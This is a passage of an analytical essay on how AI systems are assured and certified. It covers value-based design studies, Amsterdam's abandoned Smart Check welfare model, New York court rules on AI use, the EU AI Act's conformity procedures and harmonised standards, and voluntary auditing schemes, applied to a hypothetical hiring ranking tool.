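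The most useful finding for an auditor may be that the students largely missed environmental values, which made up about 1% of the value ideas in the ethical analyses and none of those in the roadmaps. Students planned a toy full of electronics and AI functions without discussing its waste or energy use. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, a companion paper whose study also had 71 participants, reports that individual values and values already popular in public debate were overrepresented. A team can therefore answer all three questions conscientiously, fill a long register and still overlook a whole class of harm.

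The rough benchmark suggested earlier for auditors, 16 to 19 values per person, comes from a working version of this study. The published averages for the three products run from 16.1 to 19.4, so the "stakeholders" whom Spiekermann and Winkler mention were almost certainly the students. A rejected applicant who talks to the vendor for half an hour, without the students' six hours of ethics lectures, will probably name fewer values, so an auditor should lower the benchmark.

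The claim of ten times more harms comes from the same working paper, but the numbers in the published study are ten and zero, which do not give a ratio of ten.

The case studies with companies offer anecdotes but no measurements of a finished system. The chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform said he would "definitely use it again" because it served stakeholders better than the usual "founder-mentality". Spiekermann and Winkler also say that VBE leads to more sustained investments, but they give no figures. Nobody reported whether Yoma's users fared better or whether the telemedicine start-up's patients got more equal care.

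Bednar, like Winkler, was Spiekermann's doctoral student, so all of these studies come from the circle that created the method. This is normal for a young method, but it makes independent work more valuable. No well-known study from outside this circle compares finished systems built with VBE and without it. The evidence so far supports the modest claim that structured ethical questions help people think of more values and harms. It is still unknown whether developers then act on those ideas or whether users notice a difference.

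### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A welfare project in Amsterdam shows how a careful design process can turn out when its results are measured. The city wanted a model, called Smart Check, to flag welfare applications that deserved a closer look. It had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported on the project in June 2025, after the city had given them unusual access to the model and its results.

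The city did not use IEEE 7000, but much of what it did would count in its favor in a Value Register. It consulted outside experts and the Participation Council, a body that represents people on benefits. It chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, limited it to 15 factors, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city's stated aim was to investigate fewer people while finding more of the faulty applications, and to treat applicants more evenly than caseworkers did.

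The team trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations and then tested it for bias. This first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals, even though nationality was not one of its inputs. The team adjusted the weight of different groups in the training data, and in a new test the difference largely disappeared.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications over three months, alongside its caseworkers. Bias returned in a different direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at picking out the applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project late that year, after spending roughly half a million euros.

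Chance may explain part of the reversal. The model flagged only some of the 1,600 applicants and wrongly flagged fewer still, so splitting the wrong flags by sex and nationality leaves small groups. The applicants in the pilot may also have differed from the people in the old files. Whatever the cause, the city could no longer justify calling the model fair, and it had not achieved the efficiency it wanted.

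People drew opposite lessons from this. Officials who had worked on Smart Check thought the city had acted responsibly because it set out its aims, measured the results on a small scale and stopped when they were poor. In their view, the safeguards worked, and the alternative was to keep relying on caseworkers whose own biases get less scrutiny.

Critics objected to the project itself. The Participation Council had opposed it before the pilot, and the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart, who had advised the city informally, thought it had basic problems that no adjustment could fix. They did not want the city to treat people who ask for help as potential fraudsters, which it would still have done with a model whose error rates were perfectly equal.

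Both readings are partly right because they concern different claims. An auditor who examined the file just before the pilot would probably have found it in good order, since it recorded consultation, a known bias and a successful correction. Only the pilot showed what the model would do with new applicants. But no pilot could have answered the council's objection, which the design process had uncovered early, when the city could have acted on it at little cost.

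One project cannot show how often this happens. The public knows about Smart Check because Amsterdam ran a pilot and shared the results. A city that skipped the pilot would have had the same reassuring documentation. Other carefully designed systems may also have performed well without receiving press coverage.

### Procedure in the New York courts

Unlike Amsterdam, the New York courts mostly have no measurements to check their paperwork against, according to *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026). Williams, who works in the state's court system, analysed its rules and guidance on AI, along with reports and training materials from bar associations. These materials address a serious problem. A public database lists more than 2,200 incidents in which legal documents contained invented cases or similar errors generated by AI.

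Under the rules, people are expected to understand a tool's capabilities and limitations, check its output and certify that they have done so. A model rule available to judges since June 2026 applies these expectations to people who represent themselves as well as to lawyers. Williams argues that nobody can decide how much to rely on a tool without knowing how often it fails at a given task, how badly, and how likely someone is to notice. The official documents repeatedly call for this information, including error rates and independent tests, but hardly any of it exists.

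Institutions prescribe procedures such as written policies, training and human review in place of evidence, a substitution Williams calls a category error. They also tell legal aid organisations to track their own error rates, although these organisations have little money or expertise to do so. When the courts' technology division approves a tool, the approval means only that the tool is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular legal task.

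*Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case that Williams cites, supports the argument less well than it seems to. A lawyer filed documents containing invented material even though the firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. Williams objects that the policy did not say how much verification the tool and the task required. But a lawyer can check whether a case exists without knowing the tool's error rate. The simpler explanation is that the lawyer ignored a sound rule, which a published failure rate might not have prevented.

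A lawyer who looks up every citation in a brief is testing the brief, even if a procedure requires the check. If the check is reliable, it protects the client whatever the tool's average failure rate. Such procedures produce test evidence about each document, which a design file does not.

Williams has a good answer when the error is an omission. Review can find a false statement, but it can't easily find what the tool left out, such as a higher court's decision that settles the matter. The lawyer would have to repeat the research, because nothing on the page shows that the decision is missing. Similarly, recruiters who use the ranking tool may notice an unsuitable person among the top twenty, but they never see the suitable one in 34th place. A vendor that lists "human review" as a control in its Value Register has covered only the errors that appear in what reviewers see.

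The claim that no adequate evidence exists also needs qualification. Williams cites studies in which general-purpose models answered 58–82% of questions about case law incorrectly, and commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17–33% of queries. In a test of software that looks for faulty citations, the most sensitive system found 83% of the errors but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. Williams argues that each study covers a few tools at one moment, so a lawyer cannot use the results to predict how today's version will handle a particular task. This criticism is fair, but the error rates are enough to justify distrust of the tools.

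The analysis also concerns people who use AI tools, while IEEE 7000 is for people who design them. A lawyer can't retrain the model or remove a dangerous feature, so a procedure can only affect how carefully the lawyer works. A design team can change the product, and its interviews may reveal a requirement that nobody had thought of. Williams does not study whether a process helps in this way, or compare courts that have such rules with courts that don't. The paper therefore shows that institutions ask for measurements and settle for procedures, but it can't show how well the procedures work.

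The most relevant part for the buyer of the ranking tool, who is also a user, is the exception: software that sorts documents for relevance in lawsuits. Courts have accepted it for more than a decade, based on measured error rates. Williams gives three reasons this was possible: the software classifies a fixed set of documents, people can establish the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost, and the standard the software has to meet is itself a rate.

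Ranking applicants for a shortlist fits the first and third conditions well. The second is harder to meet because people disagree about who is suitable, but a panel could judge a sample of applications without seeing the tool's scores. The rejection letters are more like a legal brief, since each is newly written and one bad sentence can cause harm. The buyer therefore has less excuse for accepting procedure in place of measurement for the shortlist than a New York judge has for a brief, but about the same excuse for the letters.

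## What EU law and certification schemes accept as evidence

The buyer can decide how much measurement to demand, but a vendor that sells the ranking tool in the European Union must also comply with EU law. For decades, EU product law has let manufacturers use approved procedures in place of some product checks, and the AI Act of 2024 builds on the same system.

### The EU's conformity modules

Decision 768/2008/EC sets out procedures called conformity modules. When lawmakers write rules for a type of product, such as toys or lifts, they choose some of these modules, and the manufacturer follows one of them. The Decision itself does not bind manufacturers directly. The table lists the modules most relevant here.

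| Module | What the manufacturer does | What the notified body examines |
|---|---|---|
| A: internal production control | Tests and documents the product, then declares that it conforms | Nothing |
| B: type examination | Submits a design, usually with a specimen | The design, and usually the specimen |
| D: production quality assurance, after B | Runs an approved quality system for production and final testing | The quality system |
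| F: product verification, after B | Makes products that match the approved type | Every product, or a random sample from each batch |
| H: full quality assurance | Runs an approved quality system for design, production and testing | The quality system |
| H1: full quality assurance with design examination | As in H, and submits the design | The quality system and the design |

Under modules D and H, an approved quality system replaces the notified body's examination of individual products. The manufacturer does the testing. Its quality system must specify which tests staff carry out and how often, and the notified body audits the records. The notified body may also visit unannounced and test products. That these checks are optional matters, because PIP used a route similar to H1 and its notified body never had the implants examined.

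Under the decision, lawmakers who require a notified body should consider letting manufacturers choose between quality assurance and product certification. A manufacturer could then use module D, which requires an approved quality system, or module F, which requires product testing, and the law would treat the results as equal. But both modules follow module B, in which an outsider examines the design, so the quality system in module D only has to ensure that later products match that design. Module H has no such first step and relies far more on process evidence.

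Most of these procedures deal with differences between units of the same product, such as two lifts from one factory. Software hardly has this problem, because all copies of a given version, such as version 3 of the ranking tool, are identical. The quality of the design is what matters for software, so the realistic choices are module A, where no outsider examines the design, module B, where an outsider examines one version, and module H or H1, where an outsider approves the company's design process.

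### The AI Act's two procedures

The AI Act has two procedures of its own for high-risk systems. Internal control, in Annex VI, resembles module A. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its name, checks its own quality management system and technical documentation. It also checks that the design process and the monitoring after sale match that documentation. The second, in Annex VII, resembles module H1. A notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation.

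Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The Act prescribes internal control for hiring and every other use on the list except biometrics. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and confirms that, within Annex III, notified bodies currently deal only with biometric systems.

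The Act's recitals justify this choice as a starting point, on the grounds that certifiers have more experience with product safety than with risks to rights. The Commission can later move hiring and the other uses to Annex VII, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity (Article 43, SpringLex, 2024).

A vendor that has completed internal control signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on its product. If a notified body took part in the assessment, that body's identification number follows the letters. If the ranking tool's CE marking has no number, it is the vendor's own statement, though buyers could easily mistake it for a certificate.

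Providers of biometric systems can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards, or substitutes adopted by the Commission, that cover the Act's requirements for the system itself. Otherwise they need a notified body. AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows that product's assessment procedure.

### What a provider must record and measure

Article 17 is the Act's main requirement for process evidence. Providers must have a documented quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, and must state who is responsible for what. An auditor can check nearly all of this from records and interviews. The Digital Omnibus lets providers scale the system to their size, but a small firm's system must still be rigorous enough to ensure that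 its product complies.

Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs through the system's whole life. The interviews with applicants under IEEE 7000 could help the vendor with this process. But the article also requires tests before the system goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose.

On this point the Act is stricter than IEEE 7000, which apparently only recommends thresholds. "A fair chance for applicants of all groups" might be acceptable as a requirement in a Value Register, but a provider could not test against it under Article 9. The words "in advance" also make it harder for a provider to choose a threshold of 0.8 after seeing a trial result of 0.84. The Act does not set the number, so a vendor could choose 0.5, but it would have to defend that threshold as suitable for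 hiring.

Article 15 similarly requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity without setting a figure. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The technical documentation must contain dated and signed test reports, along with the metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and possible discriminatory effects. A provider therefore cannot meet the Act's requirements with a Value Register alone.

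Buyers receive the instructions but have no general right to the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities. A buyer who wants the test reports should ask for them in the contract.

Tests for bias can require data that the provider would not normally be allowed to use, such as applicants' ethnic origin or health. Sex is not in this legal category. The Digital Omnibus added an Article 4a that permits such use if other data, including artificial data, would not be good enough. The provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Deletion protects applicants, but it may prevent a second laboratory from repeating the measurements.

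### When an outsider may run tests

Annex VII allows a notified body to test an AI system as well as review its documentation. The body can have access to the training and test data where it needs them. It may require the provider to supply further evidence or carry out further tests, and if the provider's own tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only after other ways of checking have failed and it has given reasons. It may test the system again during later audits.

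These powers are stronger than the general duty that the EU's court described in the PIP litigation, because doubts about the provider's tests are enough to trigger new tests. But the notified body still starts with documents, and if it finds the provider's test report convincing, it has no duty to repeat the test. It could therefore accept a flawed test.

The amended Article 43 extends the main powers to AI in products such as medical devices and adds an assessment of the quality management system. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, manufacturers can do this only if they have also applied standards, or the Commission's substitutes for standards, that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system.

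The vendor can sell the ranking tool without any outsider having run it. Once the tool is on sale, the national authority that supervises the market can investigate. Bodies that enforce discrimination law can obtain the vendor's documentation through that authority, and if the documents do not show whether the tool broke the law, they can ask the authority to organise a test. A rejected applicant would first have to suspect a problem and persuade one of these bodies to investigate.

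### The position in December 2026

None of these duties binds the vendor yet. Lawmakers had planned to apply the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready. The Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A transitional rule may matter more to the buyer than the delay. If the vendor lawfully sells one copy of version 3 before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Switching to a new language model could well count as a significant change. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 that has never gone through even internal control.

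Standards are arriving slowly. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and submits it for citation in the EU's Official Journal if it accurately reflects the law. Only cited standards give the presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

One standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems for AI providers, has completed this route. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect as a harmonised standard to 14 October, and the Commission announced the citation five days later, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). No other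 standard for the Act's high-risk rules appears to have been cited by early December. CEN-CENELEC expects other standards to cover subjects including risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

EN 18286, the first AI standard with this legal effect, is a process standard. It applies to every sector and mainly supports Article 17, so it is not a source of selection ratios or maximum error rates. It is more closely tied to the product than most quality standards are. According to adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, "quality" in the draft meant compliance with the whole Act, which is product safety law. A company with orderly procedures but an unlawful product would not meet that definition.

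EN 18286 changes rather little for a buyer, although CEN-CENELEC writes that "this standard changes everything". A vendor that follows it can presume that its quality management system meets the legal requirements, but not that the tool is accurate or treats women and men alike. Following it would not let a biometric provider avoid assessment by a notified body either, because that option depends on standards that cover the requirements for the AI system itself.

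The committees that write the remaining standards will influence which tests count as adequate, so it matters who can follow their work. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised the issue with the Commission (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Rejected applicants still have some voice. adamleonsmith notes that the European Trade Union Confederation and a network of equality bodies are among the 17 organisations that could comment on the draft of EN 18286.

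### Why ISO/IEC 42001 and IEEE 7000 are not enough

Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor IEEE 7000 gives a presumption of conformity with the Act, because the Official Journal does not cite them for that purpose. Their international status, wide use or quality does not change this. A harmonised standard must come from a European standards organisation at the Commission's request. It also needs an annex linking its clauses to provisions of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission examine that annex, as Bisconti and Galisai explain.

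The two standards would also be difficult to match to that annex. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation sets many of its own objectives, while the Act's requirements apply to each high-risk system and protect people outside the company. IEEE 7000 applies to a single system, but the Joint Research Centre's review found that it only partly covered the Commission's original proposal.

A vendor can still use ISO/IEC 42001 certification and a Value Register as evidence. A certified company probably has many of the procedures that Article 17 requires, and a Value Register can feed the risk analysis under Article 9. But the vendor has to show that its approach is adequate. Bisconti and Galisai describe the presumption of conformity as a shift in the burden of proof, which spares a provider from defending its own method "line by line". The vendor must still comply, and an authority that tests the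 ranking tool and finds discrimination can act whatever standard the vendor followed.

### General duties and sector thresholds

If the Act leaves the threshold to the provider and the first harmonised standard doesn't set one either, separate standards for each sector could. Bisconti and Galisai propose this and call such standards "profiles". Under their proposal, general standards would still define process duties and the form of the evidence.

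They argue that the risk often lies in how people respond to AI. For example, if operators have learned from false alarms to ignore a model that predicts equipment failure, even an accurate warning does little good. A committee that writes for all sectors cannot know how people will respond in each one, so any limit it chose would be arbitrary for most users. But it can specify how to measure robustness or report uncertainty, because these methods apply across sectors.

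A profile for doctors' triage software might use the general robustness tests and set minimum rates for detecting sick patients and clearing healthy ones. It might also require confidence estimates to be reliable for each demographic group. A profile for railways could use the same tests with different limits. Laboratories would keep their tools and skills, and buyers could compare products.

A hiring profile might require a selection ratio of at least 0.8 among applicants whose applications recruiters read, with the whole 95% interval above that limit (illustrative figures). The profile, rather than the vendor, would set the threshold and decision rule, so the buyer would not have to negotiate them and the tool would no longer be tested against its maker's own target.

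The proposal has drawbacks, some of which Bisconti and Galisai mention. Two authorities, one for the sector and one for AI, may each assume that the other has checked something. A published limit can also become a target, so that a vendor with a ratio of 0.81 stops looking for improvements. One number may not suit every employer, though a profile could reduce this problem by fixing the method and letting the limit vary within a stated range.

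It is less clear who would write the hiring profile. Medicine and railways have specialised regulators and long experience with safety limits. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission must request standards that help companies comply with the Act and existing product laws together, but no such product law covers hiring software. Nobody therefore has a clear duty to write the thresholds for hiring, a field in which providers assess themselves. Even a committee willing to write them would have to use procedural requirements instead for much of what dignity covers.

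### Schemes that combine both kinds of evidence

Buyers who don't want to wait for 2027 can look at four voluntary schemes that already combine records with measurement, though none gives a presumption of conformity. IEEE runs CertifAIEd, which grew out of the ECPAIS criteria described earlier. Singapore's government developed AI Verify, a testing framework with free software. ETSI, one of the three European standards organisations, published *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026). *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents an academic prototype.

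| Scheme | What assessors inspect | What they measure | Who sets the pass mark | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertifAIEd | Evidence on transparency, accountability, bias and privacy | Varies with the system | IEEE writes the criteria, and an assessor judges the evidence | Certificates and case studies, but no well-known comparison of outcomes |
| AI Verify | Process checks with supporting documents | Fairness, robustness and explainability | Nobody; the company interprets its own results | Company trials, but no well-known study of later harm |
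| ETSI TS 104 008 | A specification that links requirements to metrics, plus logs and other records | Anything with an automated measurement | The provider, subject to a third party's acceptance in some cases | Two invented examples |
| Kim and colleagues | Interviews, documents, data, code and models | Outcomes at each stage, if the assessor has access | The research team's rubric | Two pilots without outcome data, and six expert interviews |

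In IEEE's CertifAIEd scheme, an assessor works out which criteria matter for the system and how serious the risks are. The applicant then gathers evidence, the assessor evaluates it, and a separate certifier reviews the result. The City of Vienna was an early certificate holder. The criteria have to apply to systems as different as chatbots and cameras, so they can't set a selection ratio for hiring. A buyer can ask whether the assessor saw test results and who produced them. IEEE also issues CertifAIEd certificates to individual professionals, but these aren't evidence about a product.

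AI Verify more clearly separates evidence about processes from test results. The company answers questions about its processes under 11 principles and attaches documents. For some principles, it also runs software that checks, for example, whether a model's error rates differ between groups. The software suits models that classify or predict, such as the scoring part of the ranking tool. The letters would need other tests, and a separate toolkit called Project Moonshot covers language models.

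The resulting report gives test figures without a pass or fail result. Singapore's government states that AI Verify does not set ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is free of bias. That disclaimer is honest, and leaving out a universal limit avoids false precision. However, a vendor can say it "used AI Verify" after measuring a ratio of 0.6, much as New York employers can comply with Local Law 144 by publishing a ratio that low. A buyer therefore needs to see the report and set its own limit.

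### Continuous auditing under ETSI TS 104 008

An audit describes a system only as it was on one day, a weakness that ETSI's specification addresses. The provider starts with the requirements that apply to the system and sorts them under quality dimensions, such as robustness or the avoidance of bias. It identifies the risks for each dimension, derives requirements from those risks, and gives each requirement a metric and an automated measurement. The result is a file that people can read and software can use to run the checks. Measurements are repeated on a schedule, whenever the provider installs a new model, or after an event such as a sudden drop in performance. If a result misses its threshold, the system's conformity status has to change.

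For the ranking tool, this could mean calculating a new selection ratio every week. The specification also lets a provider include a supplier's results automatically, which would help with the rented language model if its supplier agreed to take part. ETSI also foresees a "living certificate" that a certification body could renew or revoke based on incoming data.

The provider still defines the metrics and thresholds. It must justify each threshold by the system's use and risk, and an outside auditor, if there is one, verifies or formally accepts the choices. In a self-assessment, the same company proposes the threshold, measures the result and records that it passed. Thresholds set by law or a harmonised standard would take precedence, but the hiring vendor has none to apply.

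One of ETSI's invented examples shows how measurement error can change a test result. A customer support assistant must not leak personal data, but the team accepts leaks in up to 0.5% of outputs and log entries, partly because the leak scanner raises false alarms. The scanner finds 0.3%, so the system passes. If the scanner caught only half of all leaks and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 0.6% and the system should have failed. ETSI requires providers to identify such uncertainty, including uncertainty from any AI inside the measuring tool, but only recommends that they quantify or otherwise document the resulting variation. The sample report includes neither a margin of error nor the scanner's miss rate.

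Frequent measurement also creates false alarms. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply each week, and the ranking tool gives everyone the same 30% chance of selection. By chance, the women's selection rate would fall below 0.8 of the men's in about 15% of weeks, or eight times a year. If the provider acted only after three such weeks in a row, the chance of a false alarm in any given three-week run would be about 1 in 300 (0.15³ ≈ 0.003), but real discrimination would continue for at least three weeks before anyone acted. ETSI's other example, about sales forecasts, records a failure after three consecutive days above the limit, which seems intended to reduce false alarms.

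ETSI insists that each requirement in this scheme allow quantitative evaluation. Much of dignity has no metric, so the scheme would exclude it, and the vendor would still need its Value Register to notice what the automated checks miss.

The data also come from the vendor's own systems, so a certification body watching a live feed sees only what the vendor sends, though this is more than TÜV Rheinland saw on its announced visits to PIP. ETSI makes the provider liable for the integrity of the evidence, which discourages tampering but does not detect it. The unannounced tests suggested earlier would complement the feed.

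ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act does not require continuous auditing but expects future harmonised standards to require it. Its specification describes a method in detail but gives no results from real use.

### The assurance framework of January 2026

Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, base their framework on a common complaint that assessors tend to examine either the process or the outcome, but not both. An outside assessor interviews people in six roles, from leaders and developers to users and affected communities, and collects data, code, models and documents. The assessor then fills in a matrix covering seven stages, from deciding whether to use AI through to monitoring after release. Each topic within a stage gets separate grades for process and outcome, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

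The assessor then gives the whole system one of four grades, borrowed from financial auditing. The lowest is for cases where the assessor did not have enough access to perform the evaluation. The other three range from failing the industry's basic expectations to meeting best practice. The lowest grade is a good idea that other schemes could copy, because a vendor that withholds its test data would get a visible bad mark instead of a report that omits the subject.

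"Outcome" has a broad meaning here. For organisational feasibility, the outcome grade depends on a judgement about whether the system fits the organisation's business model and current practices. The research team based the rubric on earlier literature and its own experience. The framework gives all topics equal weight, so a ranking tool's fit with the recruiters' routine counts as much as any single topic concerned with harm to applicants. A buyer who cares mainly about fairness should therefore read the individual grades and the measurements behind them.

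The team tried the framework on two real systems. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, but the firm had already shut it down. The other, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. Interviews with 11 people revealed problems that laboratory testing would have missed. Managers at the firm had pushed for the document tool, with little evidence that it would work, because they wanted to be seen doing something with AI. In one of the projects, the developers had not properly consulted the intended users and ended up, in a designer's words, "building something that no one was asking for".

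These findings are useful, but they all concern the process half of the framework. In the pilots, Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance figures or documentation, or interview anyone from the affected communities. On the framework's scale, an assessor with so little evidence about outcomes would arguably have to give the lowest grade. The pilots therefore don't show how an assessor should combine a good process grade with a bad outcome grade.

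The team also gave a ten-minute presentation of the framework to six practitioners in assurance, auditing or governance. They generally found it thorough and easy to learn, though they had not used it. Some worried that different assessors would reach different judgements. One, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. A legal duty could change that, but the AI Act does not require outside assurance for hiring tools.

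Kim and colleagues say they did not try to show that a better process leads to a better system. They rely on the premise, which they call widely accepted, that design and governance shape how a system behaves. To test whether their framework improves systems, they would want a randomised study over several years in which some organisations use the framework, carry out its recommendations and have their systems measured again.
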